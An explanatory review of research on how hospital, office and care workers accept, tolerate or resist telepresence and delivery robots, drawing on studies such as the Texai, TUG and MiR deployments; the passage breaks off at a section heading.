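# How workers accept or resist robots and embodied AI agents in shared workplaces

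## What counts as an embodied AI agent at work, and as acceptance or resistance?

Mobile robots have shared corridors, lifts and shop floors with employees in hospitals, offices, care homes and factories since the 2000s. Employees have helped, ignored, complained about and sometimes sabotaged them. Suppose a metre-long cleaning robot turns into a hospital corridor at about half walking speed. A nurse with a trolley pulls in against the wall and waits for it to pass. Further down, a cleaner whose job now includes emptying the robot's tank sees it coming and goes on break. Neither of them chose the robot, and only the cleaner could be called its user. Whether the nurse has accepted the robot, and whether the cleaner is resisting it or is just due a break, depends on how acceptance and resistance are defined. Researchers have not always used the same definitions.

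### The machines

An embodied AI agent is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them under the control of AI software. Most of the research uses the word "robot", which has no agreed definition. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, define it as a "physical computational agent", meaning a computer with sensors and, usually, moving parts that exert force on the world. Having a body matters at work because a robot can cause problems that scheduling software can't, such as blocking a nurse's way down a corridor.

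Four kinds of machine recur in the workplace studies. A telepresence robot is a wheeled video screen that a distant person, the pilot, drives around a building among the people who are there, the locals. It barely qualifies as an AI agent, since the pilot makes the decisions, but it shows how staff treat a moving machine when they know a colleague is controlling it. A delivery robot carries goods along corridors, streets or factory routes and usually finds its own way. A social robot interacts through speech, a face or gestures. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, and its makers intend it for many tasks in places designed for people. These labels describe a machine's body and purpose, not how much it does for itself, and they can overlap, since a humanoid can carry linen or greet visitors.

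### Degrees of autonomy

Beer, Fisk and Rogers define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act towards a goal with little or no external control. They distinguish ten levels by whether the human or the robot does the sensing, planning and acting in a task. At the lowest level, a person does everything through the machine. At the third, the person drives but the robot steers away from obstacles. At the ninth, a person supplies only a broad goal, such as a destination, and at the tenth, people have no part in the task. A coarser scale is enough for workplace robots, with one added category for machines that appear more independent than they are.

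| Degree of autonomy | What people do | What the robot does | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven | Steer it throughout | Moves on command, perhaps avoiding collisions | Telepresence robot |
| Scripted or secretly operated | Write its routine beforehand, or control it from out of sight | Performs words and movements that look like its own | Social robot in an experiment |
| Self-navigating | Name a destination, load and unload | Finds a route and avoids obstacles | Delivery robot |
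| Choosing its own tasks | Set a general purpose at most | Decides what to do next and does it | General-purpose humanoid, as its makers intend it |

A robot's place on such a scale depends on the task. Beer and colleagues point out that a Roomba vacuum cleaner is autonomous at vacuuming a flat floor, but much less so if the job includes picking things up off the floor and emptying the dust bin. Similarly, a hospital delivery robot can navigate between wards on its own but needs someone to unload the linen.

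Autonomy also comes in different kinds, which a single scale hides. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish operational autonomy, the absence of a human operator while the robot runs, from intentional autonomy, the robot's own goal-directed involvement. A machine that repeats a fixed routine with nobody at the controls has high operational autonomy but almost no intentional autonomy. Of the 500 papers they reviewed, 238 used "autonomy" only as a label, without defining it. Among those that stated or implied a definition, 178 treated autonomy as operational and three as intentional. A finding about "autonomous robots" therefore most likely concerns machines that run without an operator, and should be applied cautiously to machines that decide what to do.

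Some experiments use robots with hardly any autonomy of either sort. In the "Wizard of Oz" method, a hidden experimenter controls the robot while participants believe it acts alone. The practice continues in studies of robots that use language models. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a set-up in which an experimenter approves the generated replies before the robot speaks. These set-ups can show how people respond to a robot they believe is autonomous, but they leave out much of what coworkers of an autonomous robot have to deal with, such as wrong turns and long pauses outside a lift.

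A robot's autonomy also changes the work of people nearby. Retzer and Niessen (2026) note in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* that a robot that a person drives needs attention for the whole task, while a delivery robot needs it only at intervals. This difference partly determines whether the machine is equipment to operate or a coworker to cooperate with.

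### Attitude, intention and conduct

Acceptance means workers' willingness to use, help or tolerate a robot, as shown by both what they do and what they say. In *Understanding Robot Acceptance*, Beer, Prakash and colleagues take three types of acceptance from the information-systems researcher Fred Davis. Attitudinal acceptance is a favourable opinion of the technology, intentional acceptance is a plan to use it, and behavioural acceptance is actual use. They then discuss acceptance "in a general sense", without separating the three. Plenty of other work does the same, and readers then mistake results about opinions for results about behaviour.

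Attitudes are the easiest to collect. The best-known scale, the Negative Attitude Towards Robots Scale, measures how unwilling people feel to deal with robots because of anxiety or other negative feelings. It has no items for liking a robot, and it can't distinguish a settled objection from unfamiliarity. Researchers also apply it to things that are not robots. Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues adapted it for AI software and gave it to 296 Polish students in *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025). They had to delete one item, "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot", because it made no sense for a program. How people feel standing near a robot is a central concern when they share a workplace with one, which is a good reason not to treat attitudes to chatbots as attitudes to robots.

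Studies often call the intention to use a technology simply "acceptance". Saravanos, Verni and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating End-user Acceptance of Last-mile Delivery by Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 296 people in the United States information about self-driving delivery vehicles and then a questionnaire. Perceived usefulness mattered most to their intention to use the service, followed by the influence of other people and then enjoyment. Participants did not have to receive a parcel or work beside the vehicle.

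Conduct is harder to measure, because someone has to be there to see it or the robot has to log it. It includes loading the robot, holding a door for it, freeing it when it gets stuck, and taking a longer route to avoid it. The three measures can easily give different results for the same worker, as when a porter detests a delivery robot but still loads it forty times a shift.

### The acceptance models, and where they fit badly

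Davis's technology acceptance model, published in 1989, links attitude, intention and conduct. In the model, two beliefs about a system predict a person's intention to use it, and that intention predicts use. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person believes that using the system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they believe that using it would take no effort. Researchers typically test the model by asking people to rate statements on a numbered scale, then estimating how closely the ratings for usefulness and ease of use correlate with the ratings for intention.

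Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, reviewed eight models and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). Two of its factors, performance expectancy and effort expectancy, roughly correspond to Davis's two beliefs. UTAUT adds social influence, meaning whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the system. These three factors affect the intention to use the system. A fourth, facilitating conditions, affects use directly and is the user's belief that the organisation has the equipment and support in place. Age, gender, experience and voluntariness strengthen or weaken these effects.

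Both models suit people who can choose whether to use a product, which many employees can't. If a hospital sends all its linen by robot, the ward's rate of use is close to 100 per cent whatever the nurses think, so their intentions predict little. UTAUT allows for compulsion by letting voluntariness adjust the relationships between factors, but the outcome it predicts is still use. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) tested acceptance models in a bank that had made a system compulsory, and found that the relationships between factors differed from those in voluntary settings. That system was office software, but employers have much the same power to impose robots. *A blessing or a burden?* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) cites research by the EU agency Eurofound in which top management alone decided to adopt robots and employees had no active part. Under those conditions,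 the informative differences are in how people use the machine, such as how promptly they use it and whether they take care or do only the minimum the rules require.

The other misfit concerns people who never use the robot. There is no point in asking the nurse at the wall whether the cleaning robot is easy to use, because she doesn't use it. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models* about delivery robots on the street, which people encounter without planning or asking to. Abrams and colleagues also introduced a measure for such cases, "existence acceptance", meaning a bystander's passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space.

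Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, applied that measure to 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan. Respondents saw a still picture of a cleaning robot, the same size as the one in the hospital corridor above, with a short description of an encounter, and rated whether they would accept such robots in their city. Average acceptance was high, at 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. Social norms were directly linked to acceptance in both countries, but perceived usefulness was directly linked to it only in Germany. In Japan, the other direct links were from trust, surprise and fear. These links call for some caution, because an algorithm inferred them from a single questionnaire and the researchers had fixed acceptance as the end point in advance. Even so, a model centred on usefulness would have described the Japanese answers poorly.

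Seeing a picture of a robot is also very different from working alongside one. Someone who dislikes a robot on the pavement can cross the road, but a nurse may have to work near the same robot every shift, perhaps with a manager watching how she treats it. Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) came closer to studying repeated contact, conducting 20 interviews with passersby and vendors in places where the company Starship runs delivery robots. Interviewees described the robots in terms of identity and community, which the standard models leave out.

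### Forms of resistance

Resistance is anything workers do, alone or together, to limit, change or stop a robot's use. The mildest form is complaining to a colleague or supervisor. The next is passive resistance, in which workers avoid the robot, ignore it or withhold help, for instance by leaving it stuck against a door. Sabotage is deliberate obstruction, such as parking a trolley in the robot's path, or deliberate physical damage. In DataIQ's *Brits yet to fall for the robots as job fears trigger sabotage*, Jonathan Payne, a professor of work and employment at De Montfort University, said British workers had stood in robots' way, committed "minor acts of sabotage" and not cooperated. Payne was passing on stories that researchers had heard, so his remark shows that such acts occur but not how often.

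Other forms of resistance go through institutions. A worker can file a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has to answer. A union can bargain over where the robot goes and what happens to people's jobs, and its members can strike. These actions are partly worker voice, the means by which employees influence a decision, and they need organisation that many workplaces lack. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of Reddit posts about workplace surveillance, found that users regularly recommended union action and strikes but seldom reported taking part in any. Instead, they reported everyday individual evasion, which the researchers think may sometimes grow into collective action. The study concerned monitoring technology in general, and robots may differ, if only because workers can physically block them.

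A worker can load a robot conscientiously and vote for a strike over it in the same week, so a single scale running from acceptance to strikes would be misleading. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes warehouse workers under algorithmic management (software that assigns and measures their tasks) who broke rules unnoticed while still going along with management's goals. The researchers call this "consenting resistance".

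Motives are also hard to observe. An observer can see that a trolley blocks the robot's route, but only the person who left it there knows whether they meant to sabotage the robot or were just busy that morning. Likewise, only the cleaner knows the reason for the break.

### What each kind of study can establish

Ethnography, in which a researcher spends weeks or months watching and talking to people in a workplace, is the best way to observe and understand such conduct. It can record who steps aside and what else was happening on the ward that day. But it usually covers one or two sites and can't isolate which feature of the robot or workplace caused the reaction.

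Interviews can show why workers accept or resist robots, but they depend on memory and candour, and often on imagination, because many interviewees have never worked with a robot. Retzer and Niessen interviewed 20 hospitality, manufacturing and care workers about robots they might have in future; one of the workplaces, a cafeteria, had practically no automation. Blair, Gregory and Foster talked for about an hour each with 15 staff and volunteers of a British church about a social robot that had not arrived, and almost none of them had any experience of robots. They still gave concrete answers; front-line staff, for example, wanted a machine to move the chairs. But people who give an opinion on a proposed robot are predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions are often wrong. Blair and colleagues also expect that they missed some of the more negative views because participation was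 voluntary.

A field trial puts a working robot among employees for a limited time. It shows how they behave on the job, including how they respond to breakdowns, which matter more than a demonstration suggests. Beer and colleagues cite an assessment in which mobile robots in the field failed about ten times as often as research robots. Without a comparison site, though, researchers can't separate the robot's effect from that of a new manager or a staff shortage. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause. If researchers randomly assign people to a robot that announces its movements or one that stays silent, any reliable difference between the groups comes from the announcement. But a volunteer who spends half an hour with a robot has no job to lose to it and won't have to keep working with it.

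Short studies of any design are subject to the novelty effect, a reaction to a robot's newness that fades with repeated contact. It can make acceptance look higher than it will be later, as when staff gather to take photographs, or lower. In their review of acceptance, Beer and colleagues note that anxiety about robots may come from unfamiliarity and ease with time. A single measurement in the first week can't show whether acceptance will rise or fall. Researchers have to measure again after the novelty fades, and few have the budget to do so.

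A robot's maker also has good reason to place early machines at sites with keen managers, level floors and somebody on hand to fix things. Willow Garage, the company behind the PR2 research robot, selected the Georgia Institute of Technology as a test site, and *Understanding Robot Acceptance* was inspired by that collaboration, according to its acknowledgements. This is not improper and is unlikely to bias a literature review much, but choosing a favourable site can bias a field study more. If staff at a hand-picked site willingly tolerate a robot, that is weak evidence of how nurses would respond on a ward where they first heard about the robot the morning it arrived.

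## How do coworkers treat a robot driven by a distant colleague?

A colleague steers a telepresence robot, so people who object when it stops in a doorway or stays too long in a room must be reacting to its body or to the colleague's behaviour, not to its autonomy.

The best-documented example is the Texai Alpha. A robotics company in the San Francisco Bay Area built it for an employee who lived about 1,800 miles away and kept missing the discussions in which his colleagues made the real decisions. They first tried putting a laptop on a pushcart, but he had to ask somebody to push it. The Texai let him move around by himself. It was about 5 feet 2 inches tall, with a screen, cameras, a microphone and speakers, and pilots drove it from a web browser at up to 1.5 miles per hour. While someone was driving, the screen always showed live video of that person, so people in the office could see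 who was looking at them.

Lee and Takayama (2011), in *Now, I Have a Body*, studied the Texai in three companies. Company A, which had built the robot, had been using about ten for 18 months. Company B, a web development firm, and Company C, a maker of design software, had each had two for ten weeks. At Company A the researchers interviewed 20 people and collected 79 incidents in which the robot had made things go very well or very badly. They also followed two pilots there through their working days, made shorter visits to the other two firms and surveyed 54 people across all three. Respondents had on average 15 weeks' experience of the robot, long enough for many of them to get over its novelty.

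### A colleague in the corridor

The robot was most valuable outside formal meetings. Of the positive incidents, 76 per cent centred on informal communication. Survey respondents said their unplanned meetings happened mainly in hallways, communal areas and individual offices, in roughly equal shares. Only 11 per cent happened in conference rooms, where companies usually install video equipment. Six of the 12 pilots in the survey logged in about once a week just to be around. One pilot, who was up early because of the time difference, said good morning every day to the same local, who said it felt like having company in the building.

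Pilots could also start a conversation, which is hard to do from a fixed screen that someone else has to switch on. Forty-six per cent of respondents said the pilot usually began the unplanned meetings, 27 per cent said the local did, and the rest said it was about even. People who had not known each other before agreed that they had got to know the other person better, averaging 6 on a seven-point scale, while those who were already acquainted averaged 4, the neutral point. One local was happy to meet a stranger who rolled up to the office door and said hi, but thought it would have been very awkward if the same person had popped up on Skype.

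Overall, respondents rated the robot's usefulness at 5.77 out of 7, and Lee and Takayama found no significant difference between pilots and locals or between companies. But they asked only pilots and the locals who dealt with them about usefulness. Bystanders rated only how polite various behaviours were, so the score, like the standard acceptance models, leaves out the people with least to gain from a robot in the hallway.

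Muratbekova-Touron and Leon (2021), in *Is there anybody out there?*, reached a similar view of the benefits after interviewing teleworkers, coworkers and managers in two French high-tech companies. The robots made up for teleworkers' lost "face time", meaning seeing others at the office and being seen by them. Both teleworkers and coworkers came to treat the machine as partly human, and both had to manage their need for privacy. Face time and privacy concerns go together because a teleworker who is seen around the office through a robot also sees what is going on there.

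### Trouble with the body

The Texai's body caused problems that a video call doesn't. In large meetings, pilots parked facing the speaker and sometimes blocked the view of people sitting behind the robot. Usually someone else spoke up for the person who couldn't see. Getting past the robot in a small room was also awkward. People shift without a word when someone walks up and they're in the way, but the pilot didn't, so one local coworker had to choose between stepping over the robot's base and asking the pilot by name to back up.

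Volume caused more ill feeling. The Texai did not adjust its loudspeaker to the noise in a room, and pilots did not know how loud they were. Locals still described the pilot, not the machine, as too loud. Some began shutting their office doors in front of the robot, a mild form of passive resistance that upset the pilot, who did not know anything was wrong.

Another pilot used to drive to a colleague's office door and wait there to catch them with urgent questions. Lee and Takayama compare this to the "ambushing" that earlier researchers had seen with video walls. It works well for the pilot, but a busy colleague can no longer leave the questions until tomorrow, as they could with an email.

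In the first three of these cases, the pilot mainly lacked information. Even a pilot who is considerate in person will get in people's way and shout at them if he or she can't see behind the robot or hear its loudspeaker. Lee and Takayama suggest obvious remedies, such as a display of the pilot's own volume and a warning from the robot's sensors when someone is trying to squeeze by. The pilot in the ambush, by contrast, knew what he was doing.

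### Person, object or telephone

Other conflicts would remain even with better sensors. Lee and Takayama found that staff sometimes treated the Texai as the pilot in person and sometimes as a machine, and that some pilots carried over habits from the telephone. Conflict can arise when one side treats the robot as a person and the other treats it as an object or a kind of phone, because each breaks rules that the other takes for granted.

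Suppose a local ends contact with a pilot by pressing a button that stops the robot. Anyone who thinks of the robot as a phone will see this as hanging up, which is abrupt but not outrageous. A pilot who thinks of it as his or her own body may feel incapacitated. Either view works if both people share it. If both thought of the robot as a phone, the pilot would be mildly annoyed, and if both thought of it as the pilot's body, the local would presumably say goodbye or ask the pilot to leave rather than press the button. Lee and Takayama ask whether locals who shut off a robot against the pilot's will are committing assault, but leave the question open. A pilot who feels incapacitated is likely to take the question more seriously than a local who thinks the call is over.

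Several incidents at Company A followed this pattern. During a standing meeting, a local kept turning the robot's volume up and down, as if it were a radio, and the pilot felt that someone was invading his personal space. Some pilots also treated the robot as a device. They ended a conversation by logging out, as they would hang up a phone, and left the robot standing in a conference room. A local then had to put it on its charger, or the battery would be dead the next day.

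Pilots who stayed connected caused a different problem. After a conversation, some left the robot where it was and got on with other work, usually without looking at the video. The pilots thought of the connection as idle, but the locals were uneasy because a colleague's face seemed to be watching them. Some learned to tell the pilot to go away once they had finished talking. The unease didn't depend on the robot recording or monitoring anyone, and a pilot could end it by driving off.

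This explanation is weak because researchers largely infer how people see the robot from the behaviour they are trying to explain. A local who rests his feet on the base is assumed to regard it as furniture, and that view is then used to explain why he rests his feet there. People also switch between views. The same staff sometimes called the Texai by the pilot's name and sometimes called it "it". Lee and Takayama took a separate measure by asking survey respondents to describe the machine in their own words, and 41 per cent used the word "robot". These respondents judged pranks on it to be less polite than the others did (2.60 against 3.34, on a scale where 1 is very impolite), although their choice of word might suggest that they saw it as an object and felt free to tease it. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it gives no support to a neat division between people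 who see the machine as a person and people who see it as a thing.

### The rules people worked out

The Texai had no established etiquette, so staff had to develop one. They never fully agreed about touching it. Some locals hesitated to push the robot or even touch it, while others did so without a thought. Locals also dressed the robots in hats, moustaches and leis, and some pilots did not know until they saw a photograph.

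People agreed more about volume. Both pilots and locals thought it more polite to ask the pilot to change the volume (an average of 5.13 on the seven-point scale) than to press the buttons themselves (4.11). The rating for pressing the buttons is close to the midpoint, so people on average considered it neither polite nor particularly rude, though pilots judged it more harshly than the other groups did. Hardly anyone asks permission before turning down a conference phone, so even this modest difference suggests that people treated the robot as more than office equipment.

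The rules for where to park the robot came from practical need. In scheduled meetings, it had a regular place in the front corner of the room, where the pilot could face everybody. People attending in person stood at the side of the table and faced the projector screen.

Helping the robot was perhaps the clearest behavioral sign of acceptance. The Texai had no arms, so locals opened doors for it. When it lost its network connection, the pilot could do nothing, so locals pushed it out of dead spots. One pilot said that if colleagues were expecting him at a meeting and he didn't arrive, they would look for his robot and drag it there. A local compared opening a door for the robot to opening one for someone in a wheelchair. Needing so much help could be unpleasant for pilots, and one said it made him feel disabled.

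All this help raises the question of who should steer, which Rae, Takayama and Mutlu (2013) tested in *In-body Experiences*, a laboratory study of 29 pairs of volunteers. In each pair, one partner was local and the other was about 2,000 miles away. Some locals carried the remote partner around on a tablet. In other pairs, the remote partner appeared on a Texai robot, which either the local or the remote partner drove. The local gave the partner a tour of a small made-up museum, and the two played an investment game before and after it. In each round, both had 30 tokens to keep or put into a shared pool. Tokens that a player kept doubled in value, while those in the pool tripled and were split equally. If both contributed everything, each ended up with 90. Contributing required some trust, because a player who kept everything while the partner contributed everything got 105 and left the partner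 with 45.

Rae and colleagues found that trust was higher with the robot than with the tablet, and higher when the local partner drove. They had predicted that pairs would collaborate better if the remote partner drove. The result is awkward for the robots' makers, because the main selling point of these machines is the pilot's independence. But the study had only about ten pairs in each condition, and the partners spent well under two hours together. A local may be happy to drive a partner around a museum once, but the engineers with the pushcart had a colleague who needed it every day, and they added a motor to it.

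### From Company A to Cambridge

The goodwill towards the Texai came from a favourable setting. Company A had invented the robot, and Takayama worked for Willow Garage, the firm that developed it. Only four people in the study had worked on the project, as Lee and Takayama point out, but they made up a fifth of the interviewees. All the interviews and the day-long shadowing of pilots took place at Company A, which also supplied about half the survey responses. One of the two pilots they shadowed had helped to build the robot for his own use. The researchers list jobs from intern and engineer to vice-president, but do not mention cleaners or receptionists. At Company C, the main pilots were two executives, and employees may put up with more from a robot when its pilot is senior.

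Microsoft Research in Cambridge had equally technical staff but no particular colleague to help. In 2021 it put a telepresence robot on each of its five floors and let any employee log in. *The practical realities of Mobile Robotic Telepresence* (Boudouraki, 2024) describes how little employees used the robots. Boudouraki helped run the deployment and promoted the robots with emails, posters and talks at team meetings. Fifteen people signed up. Five never used a robot, two used one once, and four gave up after a few attempts. The other four were a team that drove the robots to its weekly meetings, partly because it wanted them for its own research.

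The Texai's motor was audible, and local workers at Company A had come to treat the noise as a sign that a colleague was around. A few could even tell who was driving. The Double 3 robots at Cambridge were almost silent, which Boudouraki's team noticed while checking whether they were accessible to everyone. A blind employee could not have known that one was near, and sighted staff found its quiet approach unsettling. The team taped cat bells to the wheels so that the blind employee could hear the robots coming, and her sighted colleagues found the bells useful too.

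Boudouraki interviewed 12 employees, some of whom had never tried a robot, to find out why use was so low. One reason was poor sound. Another was that pilots could attend a discussion at a whiteboard but couldn't draw on it. In one session, the organiser asked people to raise a hand when they had finished. A pilot couldn't do this with the robot, and ended up joining the meeting on Microsoft Teams as well.

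In Cambridge, both giving and asking for help had become a burden. Locals walked beside the robot at its pace to make sure it didn't get stuck or fall over, and one compared this to taking a toddler for a walk. Pilots disliked calling a colleague away from work to free them, and one was afraid of being a bother. Some of the same people had already redesigned their laboratory experiments so that a remote colleague could run them. They were willing to make an effort for the colleague, but escorting a robot seemed a poor use of that effort when a video call would do.

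Boudouraki had a different experience at home, where she had earlier used a telepresence robot for visits from her mother and her partner when they couldn't meet in person. The robot's slowness was often funny. Once she let a kitchen door swing shut, and her partner, screaming, had to race the robot through it. People apparently tolerate a lot of clumsiness from someone they are fond of, and the early Texai pilots may have benefited from similar tolerance.

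Employees in Cambridge made little use of the robots but didn't resist them. Nobody campaigned against the robots or blocked their way, and the company eventually paused the project because of both low interest and worries about the building's security. The technology acceptance model fits this case well because employees were free to ignore the robots. They saw little use in them and found them troublesome, so they didn't use them. In the earlier Texai survey, pilots who relied on the robot agreed that it sped up joint projects (5.67 out of 7), but occasional pilots didn't (3.33), and most of the people who signed up in Cambridge were occasional pilots at best. Employees may also have had less need for the robots because video calls had improved a great deal in ten years and the pandemic had given everyone practice with them. The interviews come from one unusual workplace and can't separate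 these explanations. However, Boudouraki wanted the robots to succeed, which makes her account of their failure easier to believe.

An organisation can have reasons to keep such a robot even if hardly anyone drives it. *In Storage, Yet on Display* (Beane, 2020) draws on several years of observing a failed telepresence deployment in a teaching hospital. Beane argues that the robot was valuable as a signal, a costly and visible commitment that can help its owner secure resources. This value could far exceed the robot's practical usefulness and even work against it, and it depended heavily on whether other people could see the robot in use. The number of robots a hospital owns or shows to visitors may therefore be a very poor measure of how staff get on with them, and a robot in storage does not prove that staff rejected it.

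### Pilots who work through the robot

In the offices, pilots used the robot mostly to chat and attend meetings, and they could do the rest of their job without it. Elsewhere, pilots have used robots to do the work itself, so coworkers depend on what the pilot does.

Beane and Orlikowski (2015), in *What Difference Does a Robot Make?*, studied night rounds in a post-surgical intensive care unit, where staff often disagreed about the condition of extremely sick patients. Staff used the rounds to coordinate their work and conducted them remotely through several technologies. When they used a telepresence robot, both the good and the bad effects on coordination became stronger. Which effects prevailed depended on how far from the bedside people had prepared. The same robot improved coordination on some nights and worsened it on others, so an average opinion of it would have been of little use.

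*'I am both here and there'* (2023) describes the Avatar Robot Cafe DAWN in Tokyo, which employs 65 disabled people from around Japan as pilots. In shifts of one to four hours, they use robots called OriHime to greet customers, take orders and carry food from the kitchen, alongside staff who are there in person. After closing time, the managers let pilots play with the robots, partly so that the staff can get to know each other. Pilots in the offices had to win a place among their colleagues by turning up in the corridor, whereas the café gives them one by employing them and also sets aside time for socialising. This seems sensible given the Texai findings, although a description of the café can't establish how much the games contributed to the friendships.

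The person driving the robot is not always a colleague. In *Care partner experience with telepresence robots in long-term care during COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), relatives of care-home residents drove the robots, sometimes arriving while an aide was attending to the resident. Staff had no duty to help with the robot, but some gave relatives news on the spot or asked their opinion about the resident's care. One daughter said the aides also gave the family time to talk privately. These accounts come from relatives, who were grateful for the contact. Aides may feel differently about a resident's family appearing on a screen during a difficult task.

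The most recent trials use robots with arms. In 2023, nurses at a Helsinki hospital used a virtual-reality headset and joysticks to drive Välkky, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body, around a working ward. Dolezal, Atkin, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Striving for Presence on a Hospital Ward* that the nurses had only a limited sense of being present with patients, and felt that the robot interrupted caring relationships more than it helped them. The researchers interviewed six of the nurses who drove it, most of whom had received only one or two introductory training sessions, so some of the difficulty may have come from inexperience. But the researchers attribute much of it to parts of nursing, such as touch, trust and recognition, that designers tend to overlook when they divide care into tasks.

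*Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) describes a feasibility study on an active building site, in which a seated operator used a headset and foot pedals to control a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid with legs, as it carried tools. Arms and legs might remove some of the burden that the Texai placed on locals, since a pilot who can open a door needn't ask a colleague to do it. The researchers see remote driving as a near-term measure, because full autonomy is not yet reliable on a noisy, cluttered site. They also expect it to produce the demonstrations needed to train autonomous models. If that succeeds, builders who are used to a distant colleague driving the robot will work next to the same machine with nobody driving it.

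## Why is the same delivery robot welcomed in one hospital unit and resented in another?

An office worker blocked by a telepresence robot could ask the colleague on its screen to back up. A delivery robot has no pilot, so a nurse who meets one in a doorway has nobody to ask, and the robot can't detect that she is in a hurry. How much this bothers staff varies a great deal, even within one hospital.

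*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) provides the best-known evidence. It is an ethnography of a hospital that used Aethon's TUG, an autonomous delivery robot. The TUG is a box on wheels that carries drugs and linen, uses lifts by itself and announces its arrival aloud. Staff in the post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborns, made the robot part of their work and social life, while in the medical units it disrupted the work and staff resisted it.

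### The same robot with different patients

All the units were in the same hospital and used the same robot, and Mutlu and Forlizzi trace their different reactions to the patients. The type of patient in each unit affected its workflow and goals, how staff dealt with one another, and how they used the space around them. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. It also often broke down there because the corridors were busy and cluttered.

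Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post retelling Mutlu's findings, quotes some of the staff. On the post-natal ward, one worker called the TUG "my buddy" and another called it a delight. On the oncology ward, one of the nursing staff, who was on the phone, told it to shut up and threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced itself again. Some people did kick it, and more admitted they had thought about it. These remarks show how strongly a few people felt, but not how many of their colleagues agreed.

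The comparison is limited because medical and post-partum units differ in many ways and nobody assigned staff to them at random. Nurses who choose to work with cancer patients may differ from those who choose maternity care. Busy units also tend to be cluttered, which makes it hard to tell whether interruptions or blocked corridors did more to turn staff against the robot. Later fieldwork helps because some of these factors occur separately in other hospitals.

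### One delivery on two wards

Suppose a TUG delivery robot is due to collect linen from the oncology ward at ten o'clock and from the post-natal ward at eleven. It runs to a fixed timetable and can't load itself. Summarizing Mutlu's research in *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot (2010) explains that oncology staff often had to drop what they were doing to take a patient to the operating room. If the person who loads the linen has just left with a patient, the robot can't collect it. On the post-natal ward, the equivalent worker didn't transport patients and was always there to load the robot.

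The robot's sensors stop it before it hits anything, which is good for safety but means that a badly parked trolley can hold it up in the corridor. On a medical unit, it meets more trolleys and people, and somebody has to give way. One worker found it insulting that staff stood aside for patients while the robot "barrels right on". On a quieter ward, the robot can drive the same way without forcing anyone to move.

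The TUG delivery robot announces its arrival whether or not anyone is free to come. A nurse with nothing urgent to do can treat this as a greeting or a useful reminder. For one nurse who was on the phone, it was another demand on her attention, and the announcements kept coming because the robot couldn't detect that she was busy.

Someone then has to go and unload the robot, and if it is carrying medicines, a passer-by may not be able to. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* describes a Missouri hospital where staff need a unique ID and a fingerprint to open a TUG's compartment. The same robot can make several stops on different floors in one trip, so a nurse who can't leave her patient may also delay the next ward's delivery.

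None of these steps takes long, but the oncology staff had to interrupt other work to do them, while the post-natal staff could fit them in between tasks. A manager who timed the loading and unloading might find that they took equally long on both wards and wrongly conclude that the oncology staff were being difficult.

Mutlu advised designers who give a robot human abilities such as speech to give it suitable social behaviour too. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2010) reports that Aethon was using the findings to improve the TUG. More polite behaviour could help with the announcements. Removing the voice might not be enough, because people also respond socially to machines that nobody designed to be social. *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (2021) explores this response to transport robots. Somebody would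 still have to load the linen, however polite the robot was, and on the oncology ward that person may be on the way to the operating room.

### One corridor, two occupations

In 2016 a medium-sized Danish hospital installed MiR Hook 100 mobile robots to tow heavy cutlery carts through its basement and spare the kitchen staff the strain. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) reports a May 2020 study of the result. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them kitchen staff, and watched two robots at work. The kitchen staff also took Tornbjerg on guided tours and explained which tasks the robots did and didn't do.

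The basement hallways were narrow and had two lanes, one for pedestrians and cyclists and the other for heavy traffic such as the porters' trucks. Nobody had assigned the robots to either. The hospital and the robots' developers then marked robot lanes at the junctions, but the robots didn't keep to them because they had to steer around people, trucks and things on the floor. They often drove slowly down the middle, where nobody could get past. For safety, they stopped if they came too close to someone, but staff who didn't know this thought they kept stopping for no good reason.

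Both kitchen staff and porters found this frustrating, but the porters were much more hostile, and some deliberately interfered with the robots. What each group stood to gain can explain the difference. The robots were there to relieve the kitchen staff of a heavy job, whereas they slowed the porters down and gave them nothing in return. Clutter and narrow corridors can't explain it, because both groups used the same hallways and met the same robots. Mutlu and Forlizzi had found a similar mismatch between burdens and benefits in the medical units. In Denmark, this mismatch divided two occupations in one place, which suggests that asking whether "the ward" accepts a robot is often too coarse a question.

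The kitchen staff didn't get much of the promised benefit either. Eight of the 16 were doing the robots' tasks themselves because they felt they couldn't rely on the robots. A tablet showed them where each robot was but not what it was doing. A robot that couldn't get around a box might stand there until its battery ran down. The kitchen staff often couldn't tell whether a late robot had a technical fault or a porter had stopped it, and they grew frustrated with the porters as well as the robots. Resistance from the porters, who had nothing to gain from the robots, made the robots less useful to the kitchen staff and gave them a reason to stop using the robots too.

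The study has limits. The researchers found interviewees partly through other interviewees, which can bring in groups of colleagues who share an opinion. May 2020 was also early in the coronavirus pandemic, which was not a normal time in hospitals. Still, the robots had been there for about four years by then, so novelty can't account for the complaints.

### Getting used to it, or not

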